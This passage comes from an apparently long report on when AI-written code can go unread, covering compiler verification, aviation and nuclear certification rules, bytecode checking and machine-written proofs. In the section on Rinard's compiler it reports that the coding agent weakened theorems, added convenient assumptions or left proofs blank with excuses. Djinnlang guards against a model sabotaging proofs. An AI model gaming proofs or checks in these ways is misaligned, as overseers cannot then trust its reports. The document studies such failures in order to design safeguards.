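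Translation validation avoids much of that work. A checker compares each translation with the original program and accepts it only if it can establish that the two agree. The compiler itself does not have to be proved correct, and it can even contain errors, because a wrong translation should fail the check. Its developers can rewrite it without revising a proof, as long as the checker stays the same. However, each check covers only one translation of one program. No checker can settle every case, so it will sometimes reject a correct translation, and the user then needs a fallback.

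CompCert's developers use this method for the last phase of compilation, which the proof doesn't cover. Their checker, Valex, disassembles the finished program and compares its instructions with the assembly that CompCert produced. In 2016 it worked only for PowerPC processors. Checkers can also miss errors. When Ni and Li reported a long-hidden error in GCC, one of its maintainers was surprised that smtgcc, a tool for checking GCC's translations, hadn't already caught it. The tool's developer acknowledged the gap and promised to close it.

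*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (Rinard, 2026) describes how the compiler for Axon, a small programming language, combines a proof with checks on each translation. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote all the code and proofs in 34 days under Rinard's supervision. The basic translation to assembly has a proof that holds for every program. The optimisations have no such proof, so each one must supply a certificate, a record of why its change is safe, to a checker that has itself been proved correct. If the certificate fails, the compiler discards the optimisation and uses the slower version. This let the agent replace the method for choosing registers in several minutes without risking correctness.

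Rinard did not read the verified code or the proofs. This is probably the clearest case so far of AI-written code that a person could safely leave unread, though this has little to do with the agent's reliability. When a proof became difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem, added convenient assumptions or left part of the proof blank with an excuse. The proof checker cannot check whether a theorem is the one people wanted, so somebody still has to read the theorem and the definitions behind it, which are much shorter than the code.

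Testing also caught an error that a proof could easily have missed. The compiler was storing values in register x18, which Apple's operating system reserves. As with CompCert's oversized numbers, the formal description of the machine was incomplete. It covered the processor but not the operating system, so it contained no rule against using x18.

### GCC's rule on AI-written contributions

GCC's developers have been more cautious about AI-written code. *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly*, from the news site It's FOSS, reported that the committee that runs the project adopted a policy in 2026. Under GCC's *AI Policy*, the project declines any "legally significant" contribution that contains or derives from a language model's output. A contribution becomes legally significant at around 15 lines, when copyright is taken to apply. Maintainers may accept smaller pieces if the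 contributor labels them, and may accept AI-written test cases of any length. Contributors can also use AI to find bugs or help review changes, as long as none of its output ends up in the contribution.

The policy gives no reasons. When GCC (2026) set up a working group on the subject in April, it said the justification was as important as the policy itself, but the section meant for it still held only a placeholder. The closest thing to an explanation is on the GCC mailing list (2026), where one of the two people who had drafted an earlier version justified it by saying that the legal status of AI-generated code was unclear, that nobody could hold copyright in it, and that it therefore failed GCC's requirements for contributions. The final policy's wording suggests that the same concern motivated it. The policy is therefore weak evidence that GCC's developers consider AI-written code too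 unreliable for a compiler.

A contributor on the list objected to the draft. He had fixed many GCC bugs with AI tools that did more than suggest ideas, and had reviewed, tested and taken responsibility for every line himself. He thought that responsibility should decide the matter, and that copyright law in the United States and Europe didn't support a blanket exclusion. At the start of the year, LLVM had adopted a rule closer to his position. Its contributors may use any AI tool if they disclose it and take full responsibility for the result. Both projects require contributors to be able to answer questions about the changes they submit.

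## Aircraft and nuclear rules on when generated code may go unread

Most programmers decide for themselves how much compiler output to inspect. But companies that write software for aircraft or nuclear plants must satisfy a regulator, so their industries have written rules about it. These rules are unusually explicit about what must replace reading the output, and they cover programs that generate source code as well as compilers.

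### How aviation grades software

The main standard for aircraft software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011. RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE, publishes an equivalent text. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as one way to show that software meets its regulations. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a company may propose another way, but if it chooses DO-178C, it has to follow every part of the standard that applies.

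DO-178C sorts software into levels from A to E by the harm a failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Regulators want such failures to be so rare that nobody expects even one in the whole operating life of an aircraft type. Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains where the usual figure comes from. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all, and each has 10 systems that could fail catastrophically in 10 ways. To make even one such failure unlikely, each of the 100 kinds can have a probability per flight hour of only about

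$$\frac{1}{10^{7}\times 100}=10^{-9}$$

Nobody could confirm such a rate by testing, since a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. DO-178C instead requires evidence that the software is correct, and more evidence at higher levels. The previous edition, DO-178B, set 66 objectives for work such as reviews, tests and documentation. All 66 applied at Level A, but only 28 at Level D.

As of 2011, according to Rushby, nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error. Rushby partly credits this record to factors outside the standard, such as thorough accident investigations, designs that change slowly and experienced suppliers. Software later contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, when it pushed the nose down because of readings from one faulty sensor. But it was doing what its designers had specified, so comparing the machine code with the source would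 not have exposed the problem.

### Code that the compiler adds

Under DO-178C, engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the program the tests exercised. *Object-Oriented Technology Verification Phase 3 Report* (Chilenski and Kurtz, 2007), a Boeing study for the FAA, explains that both steps are necessary because the tests can reveal a missing function, and the coverage measurement a function that nobody asked for, since no test reaches it.

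Engineers may measure test coverage on the source code, but tests can run every source statement without taking branches that the compiler added. Paragraph 6.4.4.2b of DO-178C addresses this gap at Level A. It requires engineers to verify that any object code added by a compiler, linker "or other means" is correct if they can't trace it directly to source statements. The requirement applies to code with branches or side effects that are not immediately apparent in the source.

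The rule dates from 1992, but DO-178B left it out of its summary tables, and some companies resisted it. DO-178C lists it as an objective, as Morton recounts in *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9*, a paper from the testing-tool company LDRA.

The standard's own example is an array-bounds check. Suppose a program in Ada, a language often used in aviation, adds up the fuel in eight tanks:

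```ada
Total := Total + Level (I);   -- Level has entries 1 to 8
```

Ada treats it as an error if `I` is less than 1 or more than 8. The compiler therefore produces machine code that does roughly this:

```
if I < 1 or I > 8, jump to the error routine
add entry I of Level to Total
```

A test that runs this line once covers the source statement without taking the jump. In a good design no other test will take it either, because the rest of the program keeps `I` within range. Engineers therefore can't rely on coverage here. According to Morton, they must confirm by review, analysis or testing that the limits in the machine code match the real limits of the table, and that the check uses the variable that selects the entry. If the compiler compared `I` with 80, or checked some other variable, the program could read memory beyond the table.

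The paragraph covers only code that the compiler adds. When GCC deleted a safety check from the Linux driver, it left no extra code to trace. An aircraft project would have to prevent that kind of deletion through its coding rules or catch it by testing the finished program.

Engineers can find code the compiler added by comparing the entire source with its assembly listing by hand, a method that regulators accepted in 2002. More often, Morton writes, they compile a sample containing every kind of statement the program uses and study the result. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016) analyses one release of the company's Ada compiler, running on Windows and producing code for one type of PowerPC processor. Such findings apply only to the compiler and settings studied, and companies often cite this as a reason not to update a compiler, even when there are good reasons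 to.

The sampling method assumes that a compiler translates a statement the same way wherever it appears. Morton acknowledges this risk, and Ni and Li's tests suggest that it matters, since only large programs exposed the errors they found. A sample is probably better at revealing the code a compiler routinely adds than at revealing its mistakes.

Once engineers know which statements lead to added code, they can avoid those statements. Otherwise they can write requirements for the added code and test it against them, as the testing company Rapita Systems recommends. So at Level A, the most critical level, people still read at least a sample of the compiler's output. The paragraph doesn't apply below Level A.

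### When a project can rely on a tool

RTCA published a companion standard, DO-330, for tool qualification. According to AdaCore, the RTCA committee wanted to encourage automation, provided that the tools were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced. A project has to qualify a tool only if it uses the tool to meet an objective of DO-178C without verifying the tool's output. Compilers usually don't need to be qualified because engineers test the compiled machine code.

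There are five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. The level depends on how critical the software is and what the tool could do wrong. A code generator can put an error into the aircraft, whereas a checking tool can only miss one. The rules are somewhat stricter for a checking tool if engineers also use its results to justify skipping other work. The FAA's guidance gives these levels:

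| Software level | Generates code for the aircraft | Checks code, and lets engineers skip other work | Only checks code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Many aircraft and nuclear engineers design control software in tools such as Simulink or SCADE instead of writing the code by hand. They draw a model, a diagram in which boxes represent calculations and lines represent the signals passed between them. A code generator then turns the model into source code.

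Engineers have to review and test code from an unqualified generator as if a person had written it. Denney and Fischer's *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software* gives an example of how awkward this can be, from NASA's Constellation spacecraft programme. The generated code stored the craft's speed in `sin_theta`, a variable reused from an unrelated calculation. More than 100 lines later, it divided that variable by the speed of sound to get the Mach number, so a reviewer who trusted the name would mistake the line for trigonometry.

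AdaCore designed QGen, which turns Simulink models into C or Ada, to qualify at TQL-1. In *Streamlining Software Development with Certifiable Code Generation*, an AdaCore paper written while the company was still qualifying QGen, Taft explains that users of a TQL-1 generator don't have to review and test the generated source code separately. They can concentrate on verifying the model and the finished application.

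Qualification at this level takes about as much rigour as approval of the flight software itself. The developers have to write detailed requirements for the generator and test it against them. For a box that adds two signals, a requirement might specify the exact C statement the generator must write for each type of number. The developers also have to define a safe subset of the modelling language, so that engineers can't give the generator a construct nobody has examined.

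The qualification applies to a fixed version of the tool. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a project can reuse an earlier qualification without further work only if the tool's version, requirements, qualification level, records and operating environment all stay the same. If the tool changes, engineers have to analyse which parts of the old evidence still hold, and the applicant must prove that the new situation is equivalent. Taft notes that projects often stay on an old version for this reason, so one company may use several versions of the same tool.

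All this evidence is about the generator. It justifies leaving the generated code unread because the generator applies the same tested rules to every model, but engineers still have to verify the model itself.

### CompCert's approvals

CompCert, the compiler with a correctness proof, received a similar exemption in early 2026. According to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), this was the first time a project could claim credit for its choice of compiler in critical aircraft software under DO-178C. The approval covers a computer for the ATR 42 and 72, two turboprop airliners. The computer's developers can replace certain tests of the object code with formal verification of the source, because CompCert's proof ensures that the results also hold for the object code. AbsInt, which sells CompCert, gives no figures for the testing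 this saves.

CompCert had already passed a nuclear approval. Leroy and colleagues, in a paper with engineers from the German engine maker MTU, describe the software that controls MTU's emergency diesel engines for nuclear plants. If a plant loses grid power, each engine can drive a generator to provide up to 7 megawatts. Part of the software is handwritten C, and SCADE generates the rest from models. The software must comply with IEC 60880, an international standard for software with the most important safety functions in a nuclear plant.

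MTU had previously used an ordinary commercial compiler with optimisation turned off, to keep the machine code traceable and reduce the risk of errors. New compiler bugs still appeared from time to time, and MTU had to assess each one and sometimes change its code and review checklists.

MTU accepts a critical tool only if there is evidence of structured development, good user experience and successful validation. For CompCert, it divided the validation among several methods:

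- A test suite covers the preprocessor, an ordinary tool that prepares the source text for CompCert.
- CompCert's proof covers most of the translation from C to assembly.
- Valex compares the finished program with the assembly.
- Astrée looks for undefined behaviour.
- A rule checker helps keep the source within a simple subset of C.

MTU also had to qualify Astrée and Valex, since the argument for CompCert relied on them.

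With CompCert, MTU could use optimisation, which cut the worst-case load on the processor by about 28 percent and the program's stack, the memory that holds temporary values, by around 40 percent. These figures compare optimised with unoptimised code, so they measure what MTU gained from optimisations it could trust, not whether CompCert optimises better than other compilers. MTU still tests the complete system on a simulator and then on a real engine.

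### Checking every translation at Framatome

Framatome, a French nuclear company, uses CompCert in a different arrangement, which Kreckel and Bérard, in *Certified Translation in TXS Core* (2026), describe. Engineers build a diagram out of more than 100 kinds of ready-made blocks, each already qualified. A generator converts the diagram into C, which the engineers are not allowed to edit. A separate verifier then compares all the generated C with the diagram and checks that:

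1. the code contains exactly the same blocks as the diagram;
2. signals connect the same blocks in both;
3. each block runs before any block that uses its result.

For example, the diagram might send a temperature reading through a filter and then to an alarm. If the code ran the alarm first, the alarm would act on an old value, and the verifier would reject the code. Framatome wrote the verifier separately from the generator and in a different programming language so that the two would not share a mistake. CompCert then compiles the C code.

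Three simple checks are enough because the C code consists almost entirely of calls to the blocks and copies of signals between them. The diagram also fully specifies what the code should do.

There can be thousands of these copies in a row, and CompCert's machine code for them was roughly twice as large and slow as GCC's. Bérard has been developing an optimisation that merges neighbouring copies, and a proof that it is correct. In a test with code from a reactor protection system, the optimisation made these sections 1.9 times smaller and faster, matching GCC's. Framatome still has to validate the final control system.

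Developers use the same approach for Copilot, a language for writing programs that monitor other systems (not the coding assistant). *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) cites a verifier for the C code that Copilot generates. There is good reason to check each output, because the paper also cites several reports of bugs in the generator, including one about C code that accessed memory outside a buffer.

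### Whether a language model could qualify

In principle, a company could use AI-written code in an aircraft without qualifying the model, as long as it verified the code as thoroughly as any other. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar view of AI tools in general. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not need qualification. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such verification, the tool should have a qualification that matches the risk. The paper doesn't mention AI-written code, but its principle would let engineers skip checking such code only if they qualified the model or a tool that did the checking.

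A language model would fail most of the conditions that a TQL-1 generator has to meet, starting with precise requirements. QGen's developers can define the correct code for each box in a diagram. For a model that takes instructions in English, the equivalent requirement would be something like "write code that does what the user means", and nobody can derive an exact expected result from that.

Testing has the same problem, and success on one set of instructions is weak evidence of success on the next. TQL-1 also requires a process like the one for flight software, in which engineers trace requirements through to the code. Engineers can't do this with a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training. EASA similarly notes that the behaviour of AI that learns from data may be hard to describe fully through requirements.

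A team could restrict the model's input to a small formal language, but then an ordinary generator could probably do the job more reliably. Fixing the version is easier, since the team could keep its own copy of a model. It could also run that copy with settings that make the output repeatable. Determinism, which critics of the compiler analogy such as Reece emphasise, would not be enough to qualify the model, because the model would still lack testable requirements.

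Qualifying a checker is more promising. At Level A, a code generator needs TQL-1, but a checking tool needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5. The checking tool's requirements also don't depend on who or what wrote the code. Denney and Fischer's tool, AutoCert, treats the code generator as a black box and tries to prove that each generated program has certain properties, such as using the right coordinate system for every measurement. Denney and Fischer warn that this alone would replace trust in the generator with trust in the verifier, so AutoCert also writes an explanation of its reasoning for human reviewers.

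Preparing a checker for qualification is demanding but familiar engineering work. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that searches programs for errors and checks user-specified properties, describes what DO-330 would require. The developers would need a document defining what the tool does and where its coverage ends, a plan for verifying it, a process for handling faults and a way to ensure that projects use the qualified version. Frequent updates are a problem here too, because each release that changes what the tool can do may need a new qualification.

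The low qualification levels for checkers also rest on the idea that missing an error is less serious than introducing one. This is less convincing if a checker is the only safeguard against errors in AI-written code used on an aircraft, and a regulator might then reasonably ask for a stricter level than TQL-4.

A checker can also test only what somebody has stated precisely. Framatome's verifier can account for the whole program because the diagram specifies all of it. A checker for the web shop would not test the rule about whole cents unless somebody had written it down.

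Coverage measurement would help with a common worry about AI-written code, that the model may add something nobody requested. If people write the tests from the requirements, unrequested branches will tend to show up as code that no test runs. But if the model writes the tests after seeing its own code, it could easily test the additions too, and coverage measurement would not reveal them.

### Recent work by regulators and standards groups

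Most recent regulatory work on AI in aviation concerns AI that runs as part of a system, such as one that assists a pilot, which is a different problem from AI that writes conventional software. EASA's first proposal for AI rules, from November 2025, covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning and leaves generative AI to a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. The draft guidance that EASA (2026) released for comment in June adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more advanced automation.

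EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE are preparing a standard for aircraft products that contain AI. EUROCAE once set a December 2025 target for the draft. By June 2026, publication was planned for the end of that year, according to ELISA (2026), a project on the use of Linux in safety-critical systems. ELISA also lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. That appendix may be more relevant to AI-written code than the aviation documents.

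Some engineers are using language models at an earlier stage. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace*, a 2026 SAE paper, describes a system in which fine-tuned language models write both textual requirements and more detailed requirements in the form of diagrams. A qualified generator would translate any mistakes in those diagrams into code. Rushby writes that most errors in aircraft software come from incorrect requirements, so engineers who let a model write the requirements would have more reason to review them closely, even if they never looked at the generated code.

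## Bytecode and proofs: checking code without trusting its producer

Aviation rules are less strict for tools that check code than for tools that generate it. Java relies on checking for its own reason, which is that its programs usually travel as bytecode, and the computer that runs them may have no record of who compiled them. O'Reilly's *Verification of class Files*, an extract from Java's official specification, gives the example of a web browser that downloads a compiled program, which might come from a trustworthy compiler or from an attacker. Even code from a trustworthy compiler can be out of date. OpenJDK (2019), the project that develops Java, notes that after a program is compiled, another programmer may delete a method it calls or change the type of a field it uses. The Java virtual machine therefore uses a bytecode verifier to check the code before running it.

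### Checking types before the program runs

Java bytecode instructions put values on top of a stack and take values off the top. The verifier goes through a method's instructions without running them and records the type that each stack slot and variable would hold. Under the rules in Oracle's *The class File Format*, a typical instruction needs certain types on top of the stack and replaces them with another type. The verifier rejects the method if the types don't fit or if the stack grows beyond the size that the file declares.

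Suppose the web shop has a Java method that adds the tax to a price, both in whole cents. Variable 0 holds the price and variable 1 holds the tax:

```
instruction                              types on the stack afterwards
iload_0   push the integer variable 0    int
iload_1   push the integer variable 1    int, int
iadd      replace two integers by        int
          their sum
ireturn   return the integer             (the method ends)
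```

Every instruction finds the types it needs, so the verifier accepts the method. Now suppose variable 1 holds a reference to a customer's record instead:

```
iload_0   push the integer variable 0    int
aload_1   push the reference variable 1  int, Customer
iadd      needs int, int                 rejected
```

The Java virtual machine uses a reference to find an object in memory. A program that could do arithmetic on references might work out the location of data it isn't allowed to read. No ordinary Java compiler would produce bytecode that does such arithmetic, but an attacker could write it by hand. The verifier rejects this bytecode before the first instruction runs.

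Branches complicate checking because a program may reach the same instruction by two routes and leave different types on the stack each time. The compiler therefore records in the file which types to expect at each point where routes meet, which saves the verifier from having to work them out itself. The verifier checks that the types arriving by every route fit the record and rejects the program if they don't. If they do, it continues from the recorded types.

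OpenJDK notes that checking beforehand also makes programs faster, since the virtual machine can skip slow checks later. It doesn't have to test for integers every time it runs `iadd`. Some checks, such as whether a position lies within an array, still have to happen while the program runs because they depend on actual values.

Browsers make a similar check on WebAssembly, a bytecode format for programs written in languages such as C and Rust. WebAssembly's instruction for adding 32-bit integers also needs two of them on the stack. The format restricts where a branch can go, so the browser can check a file in one pass without a separate record of types. The program's memory is one large array, and the browser stops the program from reading or writing outside it. A faulty C program can still overwrite its own data inside that array, for instance by writing the tax over the price.

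A Java method that passes verification will not use an integer as a reference, take a value from an empty stack or return from a constructor with the object half-built. This holds for every input, including untested ones. But if the shop's method contained `isub`, which subtracts, instead of `iadd`, the verifier would still accept it, because both instructions take two integers and leave one. It would also accept a well-typed program that copied customers' card numbers to a stranger.

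Verifiers can have faults too. Coglio (2003), in *Improving the official specification of Java bytecode verification*, found problems in the official rules that could lead a careful programmer to build a verifier that was insecure or that rejected legal programs. Researchers have also found errors in working verifiers that let forbidden code through. The rules are still changing, and a July 2026 draft would make the verifier track which fields a constructor hasn't yet set (OpenJDK, 2026). But one verifier checks every program on a machine, so fixing it protects them all.

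### Code that arrives with a proof

The compiler's record of types is a small piece of evidence that is easier to check than to produce. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied the same idea to much broader safety rules. The code's receiver publishes a safety policy, the producer sends a proof that the code obeys it, and the receiver checks the proof with a small program.

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had already proposed this for code that runs inside an operating system. One example is a packet filter, a short function that picks out the network packets an application wants. A filter runs fastest inside the operating system, but a mistake there could also do the most damage.

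Suppose the policy promises that every packet has at least 64 bytes and lets a filter read only bytes within the packet. One filter reads byte 12, counting from zero. A short program works out from the filter's instructions a formula that would make the filter safe if it were true. With *n* for the packet's length, the formula is

$$\forall n.\; n \ge 64 \Rightarrow 12 < n$$

which is easy to prove. If the filter read byte 80 instead, the formula would be false for a packet of 64 bytes, so no proof could exist. The producer could make the filter stop early whenever *n* is 80 or less, which changes the formula to

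$$\forall n.\; (n \ge 64 \land n > 80) \Rightarrow 80 < n$$

and this is true. Necula recommends adding such checks wherever they make a proof easier.

The producer and the receiver each compute the formula, the producer to prove it and the receiver to make sure the proof is about the code that arrived. If somebody alters the code on the way, the formula will usually change and the old proof will fail. If the proof still passes, the altered code is safe.

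The receiver has to trust the policy, the program that works out the formula, and the checker, but not the producer or the way the producer found the proof. Necula wrote that a simple checker takes only a couple of pages of code. In tests, hand-written machine-code filters with proofs ran ten times faster than filters in the usual interpreted language, which has to check memory accesses while running. As with Java, code can pass the check without doing its job, as a filter that threw away every packet would.

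Finding the proofs was the weak point. Necula used a simple automatic prover and doubted that the approach would scale to realistic programs, so he hoped that compilers would eventually produce proofs as they translated. Compilers can do that for general properties such as type safety, but they can't prove that a program does what a particular customer wants, because that requires a specification and often some ingenuity.

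### Djinnlang: a compiler with a language model inside

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes a language of the same name in which the programmer writes only a formal specification. A coding agent based on a language model then writes the program in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks that each function meets its specification.

One example is a function that finds the largest number in a list. The specification requires the list to contain at least one number. The result must be in the list, and no number in the list may be larger than it. The specification doesn't describe how to search the list.

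Most verification languages let programmers leave a specification incomplete. Djinnlang insists that it settle the output for every valid input. Write pre(x) for the conditions on an input x, and q(x, o) for the claim that the specification allows output o for x. The agent has to prove

$$\forall x, o_1, o_2.\; \text{pre}(x) \land q(x, o_1) \land q(x, o_2) \Rightarrow o_1 = o_2$$

$$\forall x.\; \text{pre}(x) \Rightarrow \exists o.\; q(x, o)$$

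The first formula means that the specification allows at most one output, and the second that it allows at least one. In the example, any two acceptable results would both be in the list, and neither could be larger than the other, so they must be equal. If the programmer forgot to require that the result be in the list, both 8 and 9 would be acceptable for the list 3, 8, 5. The first proof would be impossible, and the programmer would discover the mistake before any program existed.

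Compilation goes as follows:

1. A conventional translator turns the specification into Dafny definitions, with blanks for the code and the proofs.
2. The agent fills in the blanks.
3. A checking tool translates the specification again, in case the agent has altered the first translation. It confirms that the agent changed nothing except the blanks, and searches for commands that would make Dafny accept a claim without proof.
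4. Dafny checks the code and the proofs, with a limit of 120 seconds for each one.
5. If anything fails, the agent reads the error messages and tries again. If everything passes, Dafny compiles the code.

This fits the compiler analogy much better than an ordinary coding agent does. The specification takes the place of source code, and people can discard the generated program and make another. The nondeterminism of language models also matters less, because two runs may produce very different code, but both versions have to give the same output for the same input. Henniger and colleagues also treat the model as a possible saboteur, and the checks would stop it from changing any output, whether by accident or on purpose.

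The three test programs were a Sudoku solver, a file compressor and an interpreter for a small programming language. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each worked through all three specifications and proved all 256 required claims. The table gives the number of lines in the first versions that passed.

| Program | Specification | Claude's code | Claude's proofs | GPT's code | GPT's proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
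| Sudoku solver | 70 | 303 | 929 | 76 | 348 |
| Compressor | 81 | 448 | 2,339 | 72 | 206 |
| Interpreter | 166 | 257 | 655 | 187 | 395 |

Djinnlang's translator is mostly written in Djinnlang, and its specification is 4,088 lines long. GPT-6 Astra took several days and about $1,950 of computing at list prices to implement it and prove 2,106 claims.

GPT took 33 minutes and cost about $47 to produce the three smaller programs, including a round of optimisation, while Claude took 21 hours and cost $1,026. GPT's programs were much slower. After optimisation, its solver took 48 seconds on the hardest Sudoku puzzles, while Claude's took 0.13 seconds. The first version of GPT's compressor passed every proof but ran out of stack space and crashed on all three large test files. The proofs establish what the program computes but not how much time or memory it needs.

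Other systems have the same trouble. *AxDafny* (2026) reports that an agent produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty competition problems. Only 6 of those solutions passed the competition's own tests, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory.

Djinnlang can't yet express programs in which several tasks share data at once. It doesn't protect against code whose timing leaks a secret key, and its users have to trust Dafny, the translator and some hand-written code that connects the program to the outside world. A failed compilation may also go unexplained, because an impossible specification, a hard proof and a weak model can all look the same to the user. Henniger and colleagues didn't run into this problem with their four programs, which is encouraging, but the sample is small.

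### How well models prove code correct

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects about 1,000 problems from programming competitions, each with a formal specification, a solution in Rust, and a proof for Verus, a Rust verifier. In May 2026 the best of ten models, GPT-5.5, wrote a working program from the description 97.51 percent of the time. Given the specification and the code, it produced a valid proof for only 13.82 percent of the problems. It produced the specification, code and proof together for 6.76 percent.

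By October 2026, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had proofs for every VeriContest problem (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*). They translated the specifications and programs into Lean, a proof assistant like the one that checks CompCert's proof, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. In a smaller trial, Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, proved all ten sample theorems under most settings, while its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, proved none.

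The two results are not directly comparable because GPT-5.5 had one attempt at each proof, while Opus could submit up to 40 and run Lean freely between submissions. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore gave Opus ten attempts at the original Verus task for each of the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It proved 49 of them, 18 at the first attempt. Opus may have seen the published Verus proofs during training, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed for it to copy.

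The translation into Lean could also introduce errors. Serbanuta and colleagues ran 105 of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases, and every result matched the Rust version's. They tested 658 of the translated specifications similarly and had an agent review the other 349, with further checks on some of those.

Proving that code meets a given specification has gone from rare to routine within months in this benchmark. But the benchmark's makers provided the specifications and had put a great deal of effort into them. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well the method will work on customers' software, for which somebody has to write the specifications from scratch.

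### A proof of 13 million lines

Fermat's Last Theorem makes the division between what people read and what a checker reads especially clear. It states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy

$$a^n + b^n = c^n$$

when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, in 129 pages. In August 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote out a complete proof in Lean. According to Anthropic, they took 11 days and produced 13 million lines, including about 29,500 intermediate theorems. They shared the work through Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers including members of DAPLab (2026) at Columbia University, which breaks a large proof into statements that agents can tackle in parallel.

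Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains that people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. Lean accepted the proof, and so did independent checking software. Anyone who doubts the result can run the check again. As with Rinard's compiler, people can leave the proof unread, but they still need to read the statement, its definitions, and the list of axioms, which are the assumptions the proof makes. This proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and leaves no step unproved.

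The definitions matter because they can change what a familiar statement means. On a Lean discussion forum, Ballard and Loreaux (2023) joked about having found Fermat's own lost proof. In Loreaux's version, which is a few lines long, the theorem looks right, but a line above it redefines powers so that every power equals 1. The theorem then means only that 1 + 1 does not equal 1. To guard against this kind of mistake, Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics, which many people have read.

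Definitions that appear only inside the proof need less attention. If an agent defined one of Wiles's concepts wrongly, the proof would either fail or still prove the theorem by an unusual route. Claude's agents did review one another's intermediate statements and found several false ones, which saved them from wasting time trying to prove them.

Even a proof assistant can have bugs. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a false proof that Lean appeared to accept. The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step, and Lean's developers fixed it within five days. The false proof depended on an additional axiom, which anyone reading the proof's list of axioms could have spotted. Anthropic's proof doesn't use that axiom.

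Fermat's Last Theorem is an unusually favourable case because its statement fits on one line and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for centuries. Hardly any software has a specification that short and that widely agreed on.

### When the specification is wrong

A proof, like a faithful translation, doesn't correct a mistake in what the programmer wrote. In the Djinnlang example, a programmer who reversed the comparison would have specified the smallest number in the list. That specification is complete and unambiguous, and an agent could satisfy it. A specification for the web shop could likewise determine every output and still leave out the rule about whole cents.

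Even specialists leave gaps in specifications. Xie and colleagues had people review each specification in VeriContest, then tested the specifications against deliberately wrong answers. They found 60 specifications that accepted at least one wrong answer. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, with −1 for both if the number is missing. Its original specification accepted −9 and −8.

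A specification may also be nearly empty. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system that has a language model write Dafny code, and ran it on a standard set of simple exercises. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but only 5.3 percent of the accepted programs contained any statement of what the result should be. The model's prompt included an example without such a statement, and the model followed it. For the other accepted programs, Dafny had shown little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. A customer who heard that 99 percent of the code was "verified" would probably assume a much stronger guarantee.

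Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which ties every program to a separate specification. In two sets of Rust problems, 11 and 15 percent of the fully verified programs failed hidden tests. Some of those failures may have come from translation or from the tests, so the figures don't measure faulty specifications alone. In the second set, only 535 of the 1,316 programs that passed both verification and the tests also passed the checks on their specifications, so the code was often better than its specification.

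A specification helps the programmer mainly by leaving out the method. A reader can check that a Sudoku solution obeys the rules of the puzzle without working out how the solver searches for one. A specification can also be shorter than the code, which lets people read it more carefully, but the Djinnlang results support this only partly. The specifications were far shorter than the code and proofs together, but nobody was going to read the proofs. GPT's first compressor had 72 lines of code and an 81-line specification.

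Henniger and colleagues have a better answer, which is to include redundant statements in specifications. In a specification for writing a number as text, they state how to calculate each digit and also require every character to lie between 0 and 9. If a programmer types 100 where the calculation needs 10, the two statements conflict and the proof fails. Failed proofs exposed four real mistakes in the specification of their translator while they were drafting it. This method catches a slip made in one place, but it doesn't help when a programmer has never heard of a rule, such as the one about whole cents, and so leaves it out everywhere.

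Testing the specification, as Xie and colleagues did, can catch some of those omissions, but only if somebody thinks to try a wrong answer that the specification accepts. The shop could show its accountant a few totals that the specification allows, and the accountant would notice 11.988 at once. This takes less skill than reading formal logic, but like ordinary testing, it checks only some of the possible cases.

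Another option is to prove less about each program. The bytecode verifier enforces one set of rules on every Java program, and people like Coglio have scrutinized those rules for decades. A team could likewise write one short policy, that code never reads outside an array or sends data to an unlisted address, and require all its AI-written programs to come with a proof that they follow it. More people would read that policy, and attackers would test it harder. A specification of everything the web shop does would cover far more, but probably only the shop's own staff would find its mistakes.

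## Transpiled and minified JavaScript, and the source maps that lead back to readable code

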